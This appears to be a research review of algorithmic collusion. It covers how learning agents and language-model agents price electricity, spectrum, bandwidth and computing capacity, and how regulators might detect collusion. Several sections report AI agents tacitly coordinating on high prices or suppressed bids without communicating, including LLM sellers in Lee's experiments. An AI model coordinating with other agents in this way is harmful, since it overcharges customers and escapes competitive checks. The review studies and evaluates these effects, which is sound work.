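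Batteries probably contributed to the fall in prices, but they don't explain all of it, because there were also fewer extreme price events and more wind and solar power. In October 2026, *The great big solar soak* (Leitch, 2026) reported that prices were falling in the evening and rising in the middle of the day, as should happen when batteries buy cheap solar power and sell it after dark. *AEMO says batteries, big and small, cutting power prices* (Parkinson, 2026) reported that the head of the market operator also credits batteries with lowering prices. Customers are probably much better off with these batteries than without them, even if some of the bids are not fully competitive.

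However, falling prices don't show that competition is working as well as it could, since prices might have fallen further without the restraint. The Australian Energy Regulator also found that evening and overnight prices were still higher than in 2021 in most regions, and the researchers detected the problem in the evening. In a policy paper, the AEMC has raised the possibility of collusion through autobidders but acknowledged that the software helps to lower prices.

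The cost could grow with the battery fleet. In December 2025, batteries made up 46 percent (about 29 gigawatts) of the 64 gigawatts of projects waiting to connect to the grid. The matched sample had 6.6 gigawatts of batteries. If a few software providers keep their current shares as the fleet grows, their software will influence the price more often. A regulator that looked only at ownership could easily miss this influence. In Queensland and Victoria, which supplied most of the evidence for the effect, the standard index of market concentration is more than twice as high when it groups batteries by software provider as when it groups them by owner.

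## Do network providers that share radio spectrum learn to collude?

Researchers studying wireless providers have no data like Australia's published bids, so they rely on simulations. The most direct evidence comes from two papers that Zai and Berry wrote in September 2026. In some of their tests, learning agents charged more than competing providers would be expected to, although part of the gap probably arose because the agents had only a few prices to choose from. Higher prices also reduced congestion, so total welfare could rise even though users were worse off.

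### Competing for customers on a crowded band

In the United States, military radars have first claim on the 3.5 GHz band, followed by carriers that bought temporary rights at auction and then by everyone else, as Elliott, Metcalf and Habibi explain in *Multi-Agent Spectrum Sharing* (2026). In Zai and Berry's simpler model, an incumbent has its own licensed band and several entrants share a second one.

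Customers add a congestion penalty to a provider's price to get the delivered price. The penalty is the number of customers on the provider's band divided by the bandwidth. An entrant that attracts more customers therefore slows service for the customers of rivals on the same band as much as for its own, while the incumbent's customers slow only one another.

In the main tests, the incumbent has a bandwidth of 2 and two entrants share a bandwidth of 1. If X customers sign up in total, the last of them will accept a delivered price of 1 − X. The prices below follow from Zai and Berry's formulas for providers that know demand, and the last two columns are calculated from the model.

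| Outcome | Incumbent's price | Entrants' price | Customers | Users' surplus | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, price competition | 0.25 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.195 | 0.258 |
| Nash, quantity competition | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.281 |
| Full collusion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.070 | 0.258 |

Under price competition, the entrants' price falls to zero because their service is identical, and either could win all the other's customers by charging slightly less. The incumbent can charge 0.25 because its band is less crowded.

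### What the agents learned

The agents did not know how demand depended on price. Each agent used a deep Q-network to choose among ten evenly spaced prices or quantities. It saw what every provider had chosen in the last K rounds and learned from its own revenue. Zai and Berry averaged most results over only six runs, compared with 1,000 sessions per setting in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues.

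The incumbent ended up close to its Nash choice in both kinds of competition. The entrants did too when they chose quantities. When they chose prices, entrants with no memory (K = 0) settled on the lowest price on the list, and entrants that remembered earlier rounds charged more.

The most detailed results come from a test with two firms and no congestion. In that test, the quantity-setting firms face the same market as the two suppliers in the first section.

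| Average per firm | Learned | Nash | Full collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price competition: price | 0.233 and 0.249 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Price competition: customers | 0.416 and 0.424 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Price competition: revenue | 0.067 and 0.063 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Quantity competition: price | 0.334 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| Quantity competition: customers | 0.335 and 0.331 | 0.333 | 0.25 |
| Quantity competition: revenue | 0.108 and 0.103 | 0.111 | 0.125 |

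Zai and Berry conclude that price competition led to partial tacit collusion, but quantity competition did not. Users were still better off with the price-setting agents, which together served 0.84 customers, compared with 0.67 for the quantity-setting agents, because the Nash equilibrium is much worse for users when firms compete on quantities. A market designer who chose quantity competition to prevent collusion could therefore end up with higher prices.

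It is also unclear why the quantity-setting agents didn't collude. Zai and Berry point out that these agents play a potential game, in which a single function rises whenever one firm increases its own revenue by changing its choice. Firms that take turns improving their choices therefore move towards a Nash equilibrium, but this is guaranteed only if they consider just the current round. The two suppliers in the first section also play a potential game, and they can sustain collusion if they are patient enough. Waltman and Kaymak's Q-learning agents produced less than the Nash quantity in 2008, so the result may depend on the learning method as much as on the market.

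### How much of this is collusion?

A firm can post a high price and sell nothing, so average posted prices can exaggerate what customers pay. In the test without congestion, customers buy from the cheaper firm until its price equals 1 − X, where X is the total number of customers served by both firms. That total was 0.84, so the lower price must have averaged about 0.16.

That is very close to 0.15, a price that needs no collusion. Both 0.05 and 0.15 are Nash prices on the price list in Zai and Berry's second paper, and the first paper's ten evenly spaced prices may well be the same. Without congestion, two firms charging 0.15 would each serve 0.425 customers and earn 0.064, while a firm that undercut to 0.05 would earn only 0.048. The learned customer numbers and revenues are almost identical to those at 0.15. The higher average posted price could come from rounds in which one firm posted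 a much higher price, perhaps while exploring, and sold nothing.

The agents may therefore have done little more than reach the better of two equilibria. A finer price list would help test this, because it would bring the highest Nash price closer to zero. If the learned price stayed near 0.16, the case for tacit collusion would be much stronger.

The second paper has better evidence of prices above any Nash equilibrium. Its model leaves out the incumbent and has identical firms share a band of bandwidth 1. Two firms without memory settled on a price of 0.15. With more memory, they sometimes coordinated on higher prices, but these were still well below the fully collusive level.

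Prices also depended on how fast the agents' exploration rate shrank, which was controlled by a setting called δ. With δ at 0.99 and a memory of two rounds, two firms settled on a price of 0.15. With δ at 0.9, both charged about 0.35 in the one result that Zai and Berry show. If the rate is multiplied by δ after every round, as in the first paper's algorithm, it falls to a tenth of its starting value in about 22 rounds with δ at 0.9 and 229 rounds with δ at 0.99.

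At a price of 0.35, each firm earns about 0.057 per round. A firm that undercut to 0.25 would earn 0.094, about 65 percent more. The agents might have kept the higher price because they had learned that undercutting starts a price war, or because they stopped exploring before they found out that it is profitable. The short exploration period makes the second explanation, naive collusion, plausible, but Zai and Berry did not force one agent to deviate to see how its rival would respond.

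The effect of memory is ambiguous for a similar reason, since memory makes punishment possible but also makes learning harder. With three providers and ten prices, there are 1,000 possible histories of one round and a million of two. A neural network can generalize across similar histories, but the agents may still have had too little experience to learn when undercutting is profitable. Better training might therefore lower prices too, which matters for proposals to limit what agents can remember.

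Adding a third firm removed the equilibrium at a price of 0.15, because each firm would earn 0.021 at that price but could earn 0.024 by undercutting to 0.05. The three agents settled on 0.05 in the test, although they remembered only one round instead of two. But Zai and Berry note that prices could rise again with three firms if exploration faded faster, so a third competitor isn't a reliable safeguard against collusion.

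### When collusion raises welfare but hurts users

Zai and Berry measure the overall effect with the "price of collusion":

price of collusion = total welfare at the Nash equilibrium / total welfare under collusion.

Collusion lowers welfare when the value is above 1 and raises it when the value is below 1. When two entrants with a memory of two rounds shared a band without an incumbent, the learned value was about 0.886, so the higher prices raised welfare by about 13 percent.

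The reason is easiest to see in the entrants-only market with a bandwidth of 1. If every entrant charges p, customers join until p + X = 1 − X, so X = (1 − p)/2. Users' surplus is X²/2 and the providers' revenue is pX. The table is calculated from the model, not taken from the simulations.

| Price | Customers | Users' surplus | Providers' revenue | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
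| 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.137 |
| 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.090 | 0.064 | 0.154 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.056 | 0.111 | 0.167 |
| 1/2 (full collusion) | 0.250 | 0.031 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| 2/3 | 0.167 | 0.014 | 0.111 | 0.125 |

As the first section explained, a very low price attracts too many customers. When the band has X customers, one more causes the others delays worth X in total, so the ideal price equals X, which happens at a price of 1/3. Full collusion raises the price above this level, but total welfare is still higher than under free service. Only prices above 2/3 make total welfare lower than free service does.

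Every price increase leaves users worse off. Raising the price from 0 to 1/2 increases total welfare from 0.125 to about 0.156 but cuts users' surplus from 0.125 to about 0.031. The providers get all of the gain and three quarters of the users' original surplus. If a spectrum manager instead charged 1/3 and returned the money to users, they would end up with 0.167, more than the 0.125 they get from free service. So although congestion is a good reason to charge users, it is a poor reason to let providers collude.

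The table also suggests where the figure of 0.886 comes from, since welfare at a price of 0.05 divided by welfare at 0.15 is 0.886 to three decimal places. In the second paper, two firms with the same bandwidth and memory settled on 0.15, which is itself a Nash price. The welfare gain that the first paper attributes to tacit collusion may well be the difference between two Nash equilibria.

An incumbent with its own band changes the result. In the first table, full collusion produces the same total welfare as price competition, 0.258, but transfers surplus from users to providers. The incumbent already charges for congestion on its own band because its customers suffer from it, so a collusive price has less to correct.

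Before these simulations, *Competition and Efficiency in Congested Markets* had shown that more competition among a few firms can make the outcome in a congested market worse. In the equilibria it studies, efficiency is always at least five sixths of the best possible level if an empty route has no delay. In Zai and Berry's entrants-only market, free service achieves only three quarters of the best possible welfare. No entrant there has its own band, so none can reduce congestion for its customers by being the only one to raise its price.

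### Cooperation that operators want

Much of the other research on learning agents in wireless networks tries to make them cooperate. Elliott and colleagues trained radars to share a 100 MHz band with one another and with existing users. Each radar chose its own frequencies without communicating with the others and tried to maximize its own reward. The reward increased with the bandwidth the radar used without interference, fell sharply when the radar transmitted on a frequency that another user occupied, and fell slightly when the radar listened on one. The radars learned to avoid each other's frequencies because interference lowered their own rewards.

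The radars avoid interference that would harm other users as well as themselves, and nobody pays a higher price as a result. From the outside, this could resemble rivals dividing up a market, but it is closer to the case of the two users of a congested link in the first section, who both gain by sending less.

Designers often build such goals into the reward. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning With Mixture of Experts for Generalizable Multi Access* (2024) describes this as a common way to achieve fairness between devices that use different protocols. In network slicing, where several services run on the same physical network, designers may also let the agents communicate or give them a coordinator. In *Towards Cloud-Native Agentic Protocol Learning for Conflict-Free 6G* (2025), Camargo, Rezazadeh and colleagues let three agents exchange simple messages about shared processor time, and penalized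 agents that exceeded their default share when total demand was too high. The agents used almost 85 percent of the available capacity, compared with 57 percent under a fixed division. In *CoSlice* (2026), Wang, Choi and Chen use a language model to adjust the goals of agents that compete for radio resources.

These systems show that agents can learn to coordinate over bandwidth, but they provide little evidence about whether agents would collude against customers, because their designers asked for coordination. In the slicing systems, the designers also provided a channel or a coordinator for it.

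Cooperation can also appear without anyone rewarding it. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (Carissimo, Nagler and Nax, 2025) simulates agents that repeatedly choose a route through a network. Two routes, "up" and "down", each take 1.5 units of time if half the agents use each. A third, "cross", combines the busiest link from each of the other two. If everyone else splits evenly between "up" and "down", a single agent can cut its time to about 1 by switching to "cross". In the Nash equilibrium, all agents use "cross" and every journey takes 2.

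The agents had no memory of past rounds, so they couldn't punish one another. Some populations still jumped repeatedly from the Nash equilibrium towards the faster outcome, then drifted slowly back. This happened when agents learned quickly from the routes they took and slowly, or not at all, from the routes they didn't take. Every agent gained on average, and no outside customer lost.

But an individual agent did better if it learned more slowly from its own route and faster from the other routes. When Carissimo and colleagues treated the choice of learning rates as a game between the agents' designers, they found little or no cooperation in the equilibria. This casts doubt on simulations that give every agent identical settings, including those of Zai and Berry, because naive collusion may disappear once each provider tunes its own software.

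### Unfair sharing is not collusion

An agent can take too much bandwidth without colluding with anyone. For example, learned congestion controllers, which decide how fast a computer sends data, often share links unfairly, according to Liao, Tian and colleagues (2024) in *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control*. They argue that this happens because designers train the controllers on one data flow at a time, and they propose training several competing flows together instead.

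*Fair-Aurora* (Mbrice and Liu, 2026), a student project, tested a learned controller called Aurora against CUBIC, a widely used conventional method. On a shared link, Aurora averaged 3.03 megabits per second, 9.5 times CUBIC's 0.32. Aurora had learned to send as much as it could without causing too much delay or data loss, and had never trained with a rival. This is selfish behavior rather than collusion, because Aurora took capacity from CUBIC and neither held back for their joint benefit.

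Even the ratio of 9.5 to 1 overstates the harm to CUBIC. CUBIC lost an average of 24 percent of the speed it would have reached alone, so most of the gap arose because it used that link poorly even when it had no competition.

Two Aurora flows shared the link much more evenly. They scored 0.90 on Jain's fairness index, which is 1 for equal shares and 1/N if one of N flows takes everything. Mbrice and Liu contrast this with a score below 0.5 that they attribute to Liao and colleagues. But two flows can't score below 0.5, so the comparison must either involve more flows or contain a mistake.

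Mbrice and Liu's attempt to make Aurora fairer also shows how much its behavior depends on its training partner. One version was penalized for taking more than its estimated fair share. They had tuned it against another Aurora flow, and when it competed with CUBIC it took even more, raising the ratio to 13 to 1. Making the controller more sensitive to data loss worked better, reducing the ratio to 5.2 to 1.

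### Bidding for bandwidth

Wireless companies also compete as buyers of spectrum, and colluding buyers would keep their bids low. In *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games*, Ben Mazziane, Mboulou Moutoubi and colleagues (2026) studied companies that rent part of a network and bid for bandwidth in every round. Each company pays its bid and receives a share of the bandwidth proportional to that bid.

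Suppose two such companies each value their share at the natural logarithm of that share. In the Nash equilibrium, both bid 0.5 and receive half. If both bid 0.05 instead, each would still receive half but pay 0.45 less. However, either company could then raise its bid slightly and gain bandwidth worth about ten times the extra cost.

Ben Mazziane and colleagues prove that bids converge to the Nash equilibrium if all the companies use the same one of three learning rules, under certain conditions on how they value bandwidth. Two of the rules repeatedly adjust a company's bid in the direction that would raise its own payoff, given what the others have just bid. The third immediately chooses the best reply to those bids. None relies on randomly trying a higher bid to discover that it raises the payoff, and none gives up payoff now to gain more in later rounds. In simulations where companies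 used different rules, bids sometimes failed to converge, but average payoffs stayed close to the Nash level. The result is a counterexample to the idea that any learning algorithm will collude if there is enough to gain, though it doesn't cover patient agents that can remember and punish.

In *BLAST*, Abognah and Basir (2026) had language-model agents based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash trade blocks of spectrum, with one seller and three buyers. In one test, every buyer valued spectrum at $20 per megahertz. When the winner paid its own bid, the average price was $16.58.

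That discount isn't evidence of collusion. If the buyers had known they all valued the spectrum equally, competition for each block should have pushed the price to about $20. If each had believed that its rivals' values were spread evenly between zero and $20, the standard formula for three bidders would give a bid of $13.33. The average price lies between these two figures. When the winner paid the second-highest bid, the price averaged $20, but the agents had instructions to bid close to their true value in that kind of auction. Abognah and Basir did not test for collusion.

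In *Market Driven Multi-domain Network Service Orchestration in 5G Networks*, Dieye, Jaafar and colleagues (2020) had eight service providers bid for radio channels. In some tests, two of the providers were set up to collude and could share information. The operator selling the channels earned most when all eight competed. Collusion drove more of the poorer bidders out of the market, though the two colluders also had the largest budgets. A rule that every bidder must win at least once every three rounds kept more of the poorer bidders in the market but barely reduced the rich bidders' profits. Because the collusion was built in, these results indicate what it might cost an operator but not how likely agents are to learn it.

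People have found ways to coordinate in spectrum auctions. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) recounts how bidders in two early US auctions sent coded signals in the last digits of their bids, which led the regulator to change the rules. *The Combinatorial Multi-Round Ascending Auction* (2022) describes a less overt method in a newer auction format. A bidder can offer to accept a smaller share at a low price and still bid for more later if its rival doesn't do the same. If two bidders are similar enough, it can be an equilibrium for both to make this offer.

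The paper on the newer format analyzes theoretical bidders, and it is unclear whether learning agents would find the same strategy. Auctions for long-term licenses happen too rarely for an agent to learn by trial and error in the real market, so a company would have to train it in simulations. An automated market that sold short-term access every few minutes would give agents far more practice against their actual rivals.

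## Do agents that bid for computing capacity learn to underpay for it?

Companies that rent computing capacity from others gain from low prices, unlike generators and wireless providers. Bid suppression means keeping bids below the level that competition would produce. No published study appears to have tested whether learning agents suppress bids in a cloud market or a marketplace for graphics processors. The closest real-world evidence comes from blockchains, whose users bid for limited processing space. Most of the other evidence comes from simulated auctions for things other than computing capacity.

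### Two agents and one processor slot

Suppose a cloud provider auctions one processor slot every hour. Two agents each value the slot at $1.00 and can bid $0.10, $0.20 and so on. The higher bid wins, and a coin flip settles ties. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the loser's bid in a second-price auction.

| A's bid | B's bid | First-price: operator gets | First-price: A earns on average | Second-price: operator gets | Second-price: A earns on average |
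|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.90 | $0.90 | $0.90 | $0.05 | $0.90 | $0.05 |
| $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0 | $1.00 | $0 |
| $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.45 | $0.10 | $0.45 |
| $0.20 | $0.10 | $0.20 | $0.80 | $0.10 | $0.90 |
| $1.00 | $0.10 | $1.00 | $0 | $0.10 | $0.90 |

In the first-price auction, bids of $0.90 each are a Nash equilibrium. If both agents bid $0.10 instead, each earns nine times as much and the operator receives 80 cents an hour less. Either agent could then bid $0.20 and win every slot, so patient agents need the threat of later competition to keep bids down. If any deviation led both agents to bid $0.90 forever, collusion would hold at discount factors of about 0.47 or more.

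The second-price rule encourages honest bids because an agent's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so bidding $1.00 is never worse than bidding less. But agents can still underpay, as the last row of the table shows. When A bids $1.00 and B bids $0.10, A gets the slot for $0.10, and B can't gain by bidding more because it would have to pay $1.00 to win. The agents could swap roles every hour and earn $0.45 each on average, without needing to punish each other. A second-price auction needs two honest bidders to bring the price back to $1.00, compared with one in a first-price auction.

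In this example, low bids only move money from the operator to the buyers. When the jobs differ in value, low bids can also waste capacity. If one job is worth $1.00 and the other $0.50, but both agents bid $0.10, the coin flip gives the slot to the less valuable job half the time.

### The best-known cloud auction has ended

Amazon sells spare machines at a discount as "spot instances", and customers used to bid for them. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Spot introduces new pricing model* (2017) announced prices that adjust gradually to long-term trends in supply and demand, and customers no longer have to bid. Chelupati and Pary write in *New Amazon EC2 Spot pricing model* that prices now move over days and weeks and are typically 70 to 90 percent below the standard rate. Buyers could presumably still push the price down, but they would have to use fewer machines for a long time.

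Bids may have had little effect on prices even before the change. *Spot Pricing in the Cloud Ecosystem* (2017) reports a belief that Amazon's algorithm set the prices by adjusting a minimum price. The belief was based on nearly identical price trends for different machines in different regions. If it was correct, agents that learned to bid less would have lost machines without lowering prices.

*On a Feedback Control-based Mechanism of Bidding for Cloud Spot Service* (2017) describes a model by Sowmya and Sundarraj in which two cloud customers face a prisoner's dilemma when they bid. Self-interested bidders end up at the Nash equilibrium, but the model also includes a cooperative strategy for customers who bid repeatedly. The model doesn't show whether agents would learn that strategy by themselves.

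### Real bidders for blockchain space

A blockchain such as Ethereum processes transactions in blocks with limited space. Automated traders bid for an early position in a block because the first to trade on a price difference between two exchanges takes the profit. They are buying priority more than computing time, but the operator still earns less if they bid less.

For *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019), Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues recorded nine months of these auctions on Ethereum. Most were between two bots, each of which could replace its bid any number of times until the auction ended at a random time. The most common network software required a bot to raise its own bid by at least 12.5 percent with each replacement. Over time, the bots converged almost entirely on raises of 12.5 or 15 percent.

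Daian and colleagues show that two bots can sustain an equilibrium in which they take turns making the smallest possible raise. If one breaks this pattern, the other bids so high that no profit is left. When both keep to it, the auction will probably end while the price is still low, so the miners who ran the network earn less. Daian and colleagues think the bots they studied were moving towards this kind of cooperation, but do not claim that they had fully reached it. However, a bidder that isn't cooperating might also raise its bid as little as possible, to avoid overpaying. It is also unclear whether the bots learned from experience or their programmers adjusted them.

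A more recent case looks more like the second-price example. From April 2025, Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, auctioned one-minute turns in an express lane and delayed everyone else's transactions by 0.2 seconds. In *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization*, Messias and Torres (2025) found that three companies won 99.74 percent of the auctions. Two were the trading firms Wintermute and Selini Capital, and the third, Kairos, resold access to the lane.

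On February 12, 2026, the two trading firms stopped bidding against each other and began buying access through Kairos (Öz, Schlegel and Mamageishvili, 2026, *Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution*). Kairos won 99.6 percent of the auctions over the next six days. Arbitrum then raised its minimum price from 0.001 to 0.0075 ether, Ethereum's currency. Messias and Torres report that the average price paid fell from roughly $10–30 a round to $5.65.

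This isn't good evidence of tacit collusion, because the firms were dealing with a common reseller, and neither study shows that learning agents led them to use it. The firms also had an ordinary business reason to share the lane, since winners had used it in only about 11 percent of the blocks in the minute they had won, and Kairos let customers pay per transaction. The case does show how little a second-price auction may raise once its main bidders stop competing.

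Bids can also fall sharply without coordination. In July 2025, another Ethereum-based network, Base, split each two-second auction into ten auctions of 0.2 seconds. Anchuri, Felten and Mamageishvili (2026), in *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition*, compared 3,032 automated traders with 8,053 similarly active accounts that didn't compete for priority. The change reduced the traders' fees by 59 percent of their earlier average. In a shorter auction, prices have less time to move apart, so there is less profit to bid for. Fewer rivals also submit their bids in time.

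Simulations of blockchain auctions have produced conflicting evidence of collusion. In *From Competition to Centralization*, Wu, Thiery and colleagues (2024) modeled ten companies that bid for the right to assemble Ethereum's blocks. When the companies had similar access to transactions, they competed and bid much of a block's value. An earlier study had found mild collusion in this market, and Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the wider range of strategies they allowed. But they treated each auction as a one-off, so their model could not have revealed a reward-punishment scheme.

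### Which auction format do learning buyers exploit?

In 2022, Banchio and Skrzypacz compared first-price and second-price auctions with Q-learning bidders and found more bid suppression in the first-price auctions. The processor example suggests one possible reason. In a second-price auction, an agent can do no better than bid its true value, whatever its rival bids, so the bid it has to learn stays the same. In a first-price auction, the best bid is just above the rival's, so it changes whenever the rival's does.

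In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, Rawat (2026) tested whether the result holds for other kinds of software. The experiments covered Q-learning, contextual bandits and budget pacing, with up to 100,000 auctions per trial. A contextual bandit is a bandit algorithm that also takes observable circumstances into account. Budget-pacing software spreads a fixed budget over many auctions and lowers its bids when it is spending too fast.

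| Bidding software | Format that earned the seller more | Revenue gained from more bidders, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, constant values | No clear difference | 11% |
| Q-learning, varying values | Second-price, slightly | 12% |
| Contextual bandits | Second-price | 29% in one version, less in the other |
| Budget pacing | First-price | 27% and 18% |

The original finding therefore depends on the setting even among Q-learning agents, and it reverses with budget pacing. The number of bidders mattered more than how the agents were programmed. Rawat did not investigate why bids were low, so the experiments don't show whether the cause was punishment, poor learning or careful budgeting.

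The budget-pacing result seems especially relevant to computing. A research group with a fixed monthly budget could reasonably use software that bids less when money runs short. An operator might mistake this for collusion, switch from first-price to second-price auctions to stop it, and earn even less.

Buyers can also avoid competing by bidding for different things. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, simulated two advertisers that could bid on their own brand name, their rival's and a neutral search term. Bidding on all three was the best choice whatever the rival did. But in 18 of 50 simulations, the advertisers learned not to bid on each other's brand names, which raised their expected payoff from 0.3 to 0.6 per round. The equivalent in computing would be two agents that each bid for a different type of machine. An operator would need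 to rule out that their jobs needed different machines before concluding that they were colluding.

### Coordination is often hard to reach

*Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game* (Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi, 2024) found much less coordination in a model of public procurement. The agents are sellers, and the lowest bid wins the contract. Each agent chooses between a fair price and a collusive one, and the collusive price is profitable only if everyone chooses it. The experiments covered markets with two or five firms, of equal or unequal strength. The agents did not communicate and were not designed to cooperate.

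| Learning method | All chose the collusive price: two equal firms | All chose the collusive price: five unequal firms |
|---|---|---|
| UCB bandit | 58% | 8% |
| Deep Q-learning | 16% | 2% |
| Actor-critic | 10% | 1% |
| Thompson sampling | 4% | 1% |
| ε-greedy bandit | 3% | 1% |

In three of the four markets, UCB bandits all chose the collusive price more often than they all chose the fair one. Sadoune and colleagues attribute this to the bandits' lack of randomness, which kept identical agents making the same choices, the pattern that Douglas and colleagues analyzed. This pattern broke down with five unequal firms.

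Agents using the other methods did not always learn to compete either. With five firms, deep Q-learning agents made a mixture of fair and collusive bids 91 percent of the time. But a single fair bid was enough to stop the others from earning their collusive profit. A first-price auction for computing, where the highest bid wins, has similar protection because one buyer that bids close to its true value can outbid the rest.

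The agents could choose between only two prices, so they couldn't undercut one another gradually or learn a graded punishment. The study is a useful counterexample to the idea that learning agents easily coordinate, but it provides little evidence about agents with more choices.

### What have language-model agents done?

Companies could also have a language model bid for them. The model reads a description of the market and the recent results, then replies with a price. The models in the following experiments were not retrained between rounds, but they could adjust to the results included in their instructions. They reached high prices much faster than Q-learning agents do. However, most of the evidence is about sellers rather than buyers.

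In an early example, Lin and colleagues' *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 run two firms that chose how much of two products to supply. According to Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), each firm withdrew from the product that its rival could make more cheaply, without any communication. Some specialization would also make sense for competitors with different costs, so this would suggest collusion only if the firms withdrew further than the Nash equilibrium predicts.

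In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) directly tested the effect of communication. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both submit prices, and the market matches high bids with low asking prices. Five sellers valued each lot of metal at $80, and five buyers valued it at $100. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played every role in this test. Sellers could message each other in ten sessions of 30 rounds and could not in another ten.

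| | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Average trade price | $90.52 | $87.71 |
| 95% confidence interval for the price | $88.06–92.87 | $86.18–89.69 |
| Total profit | $451 | $613 |

Only the sessions without messages could show tacit collusion, and the prices in those sessions showed no sign of it. After the first ten rounds, those sellers no longer asked for more than $90, the researchers' competitive benchmark. A second model, used to analyze the sellers' reasoning, did detect some willingness to cooperate. In the sessions with messages, asking prices stayed above $90 and became more similar. Total profit was lower than in the sessions without messages, perhaps because fewer trades went through, though the profit estimates are imprecise.

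The $90 benchmark is also just the midpoint of a range, since with five identical buyers and five identical sellers, any price between $80 and $100 would balance supply and demand. The highest average price, $96.26, came in sessions where the "CEO" sent a message threatening to decommission sellers with poor profit margins. Sellers could also send messages in those sessions, so the result is not clear evidence of tacit collusion.

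Lee provides stronger evidence from sellers that could not communicate. Four firms used the cheapest models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek to set prices for 200 rounds. Each agent saw all four prices from the last 20 rounds, along with its own sales, profit and short notes. Lee tested 11 combinations of models, with 20 runs of each. The Nash price was 1.33 and the fully collusive price was 2.05.

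| Models running the four firms | Collusion index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

The index for GPT is negative because its firms' prices drifted so high that they lost customers and profit, not because the firms competed. Mixing models didn't reliably reduce collusion, although the market with one of each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. None of the differences between the two-model markets and their single-model counterparts remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests.

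The high prices seem to have depended more on the models' opening prices than on punishment. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, both above the collusive price. They cut prices quickly at first, then nearly stopped. After round 30, they cut their price only about a fifth of the time in the round after a rival newly undercut them. A firm that dropped to 1.50 while its rivals stayed at the collusive price would have raised its profit for that round from 0.20 to 0.34. This looks closer to naive collusion than to a reward-punishment scheme. The agents often mentioned cooperation in their notes, but such notes are not a reliable guide to why a model chose a price.

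### Would these results carry over to computing capacity?

Agents can suppress the price only if their bids affect it, which rules out markets with posted prices such as Amazon's, and only if capacity is scarce. If the provider in the first example had two slots and each agent wanted only one, the competitive price would be whatever minimum the provider had set, and bids of 10 cents would not show that the agents were suppressing the price.

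The same few buyers would need to bid against each other often. That is more plausible for a specialized cluster with a handful of large customers than for a general cloud service, where a newcomer can outbid the others at any time. The buyers' needs would also have to be fairly flexible. An agent with a deadline tonight can't easily let a rival have the next slot, and one that needs hundreds of machines at once may not be able to split them with a rival.

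Most of these simulations also have a passive operator. A real operator could raise its minimum price, as Arbitrum did within a week, or keep machines for its own use. Agents would have to learn to keep bids low without provoking such a response, which could make collusion less profitable than in the simulations.

It is uncertain whether language models would underpay or overpay. Lee's sellers ended up with high prices partly because they opened high and stopped adjusting. Buyers that stopped adjusting in the same way would keep underpaying if they opened with low bids, but might keep overpaying if they opened close to their true value. Running the same models as buyers in an hourly processor auction, with no message channel, would show which is more common.

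## How can collusion be told apart from scarcity and market power?

Researchers who simulate a market know every agent's costs, bids and code, but an investigator of a real market may have only a list of prices. Operators usually have the bids as well, and a regulator with legal powers might be able to test the software or find out how a company trained it. Investigators with more access can rule out more innocent explanations, but that access is more expensive. No single test catches every kind of collusion.

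### Prices alone

In the two-supplier example from the first section, both the Nash price (1/3) and the collusive price (1/2) are above the production cost of zero, so a screen that flags any price above cost would flag both. Only a colluding supplier could gain by changing its quantity on its own. It could supply 3/8 instead of 1/4 and raise its profit for that round by 12.5 percent. Scarcity could also produce a price of 1/2, but then neither supplier would have anything more to sell.

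Flagging only prices above the Nash level would work if the investigator knew that level. As Bichler and colleagues point out, calculating it requires knowledge of costs and demand that researchers rarely have for real markets. Even a modest error about costs can make competition look like collusion. If each supplier had a cost of 1/4 per unit, the Nash equilibrium would be for each to supply 1/4 at a price of 1/2, the same quantity and price that two colluding suppliers with no costs would choose.

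Price data are more useful with a comparison group. Bichler and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and co-authors. Where two stations competed locally and both adopted pricing software, margins rose by 28 percent. Stations without a local competitor did not change their prices. If the software had only helped stations use their existing market power, the local monopolies should probably have raised prices too. A grid operator could easily make a similar comparison if it knew when each company had adopted its software, but Australia's operator, for example, doesn't record this. The comparison also can't show whether the stations were punishing each other or had reached high prices through naive collusion.

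### Full bids

An auction operator has every bid and knows the rule that turns bids into prices, so it can change one company's bid, keep the others fixed and recalculate the result. Researchers did this to measure deviation gains on the simulated seven-location grid and to test the conduct of Australian batteries.

The calculation still requires the company's costs. Suppose the two suppliers are colluding fully, and the operator wrongly believes that each unit costs them c to produce. The gain from deviating will then appear to be

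apparent gain = (1/4 − c)² / 4.

This is 1/64 at the true cost of zero, about a third of that at an assumed cost of 0.1, and zero at 0.25. A supplier that convinced the operator that its costs were 0.25 would look perfectly competitive. That would be easier for a battery than for a gas plant, because a battery's costs can't be checked against public fuel prices. Errors about capacity cause false alarms instead. If the operator believes that a plant can produce 3/8 when it can produce only 1/4, scarcity will look like collusion.

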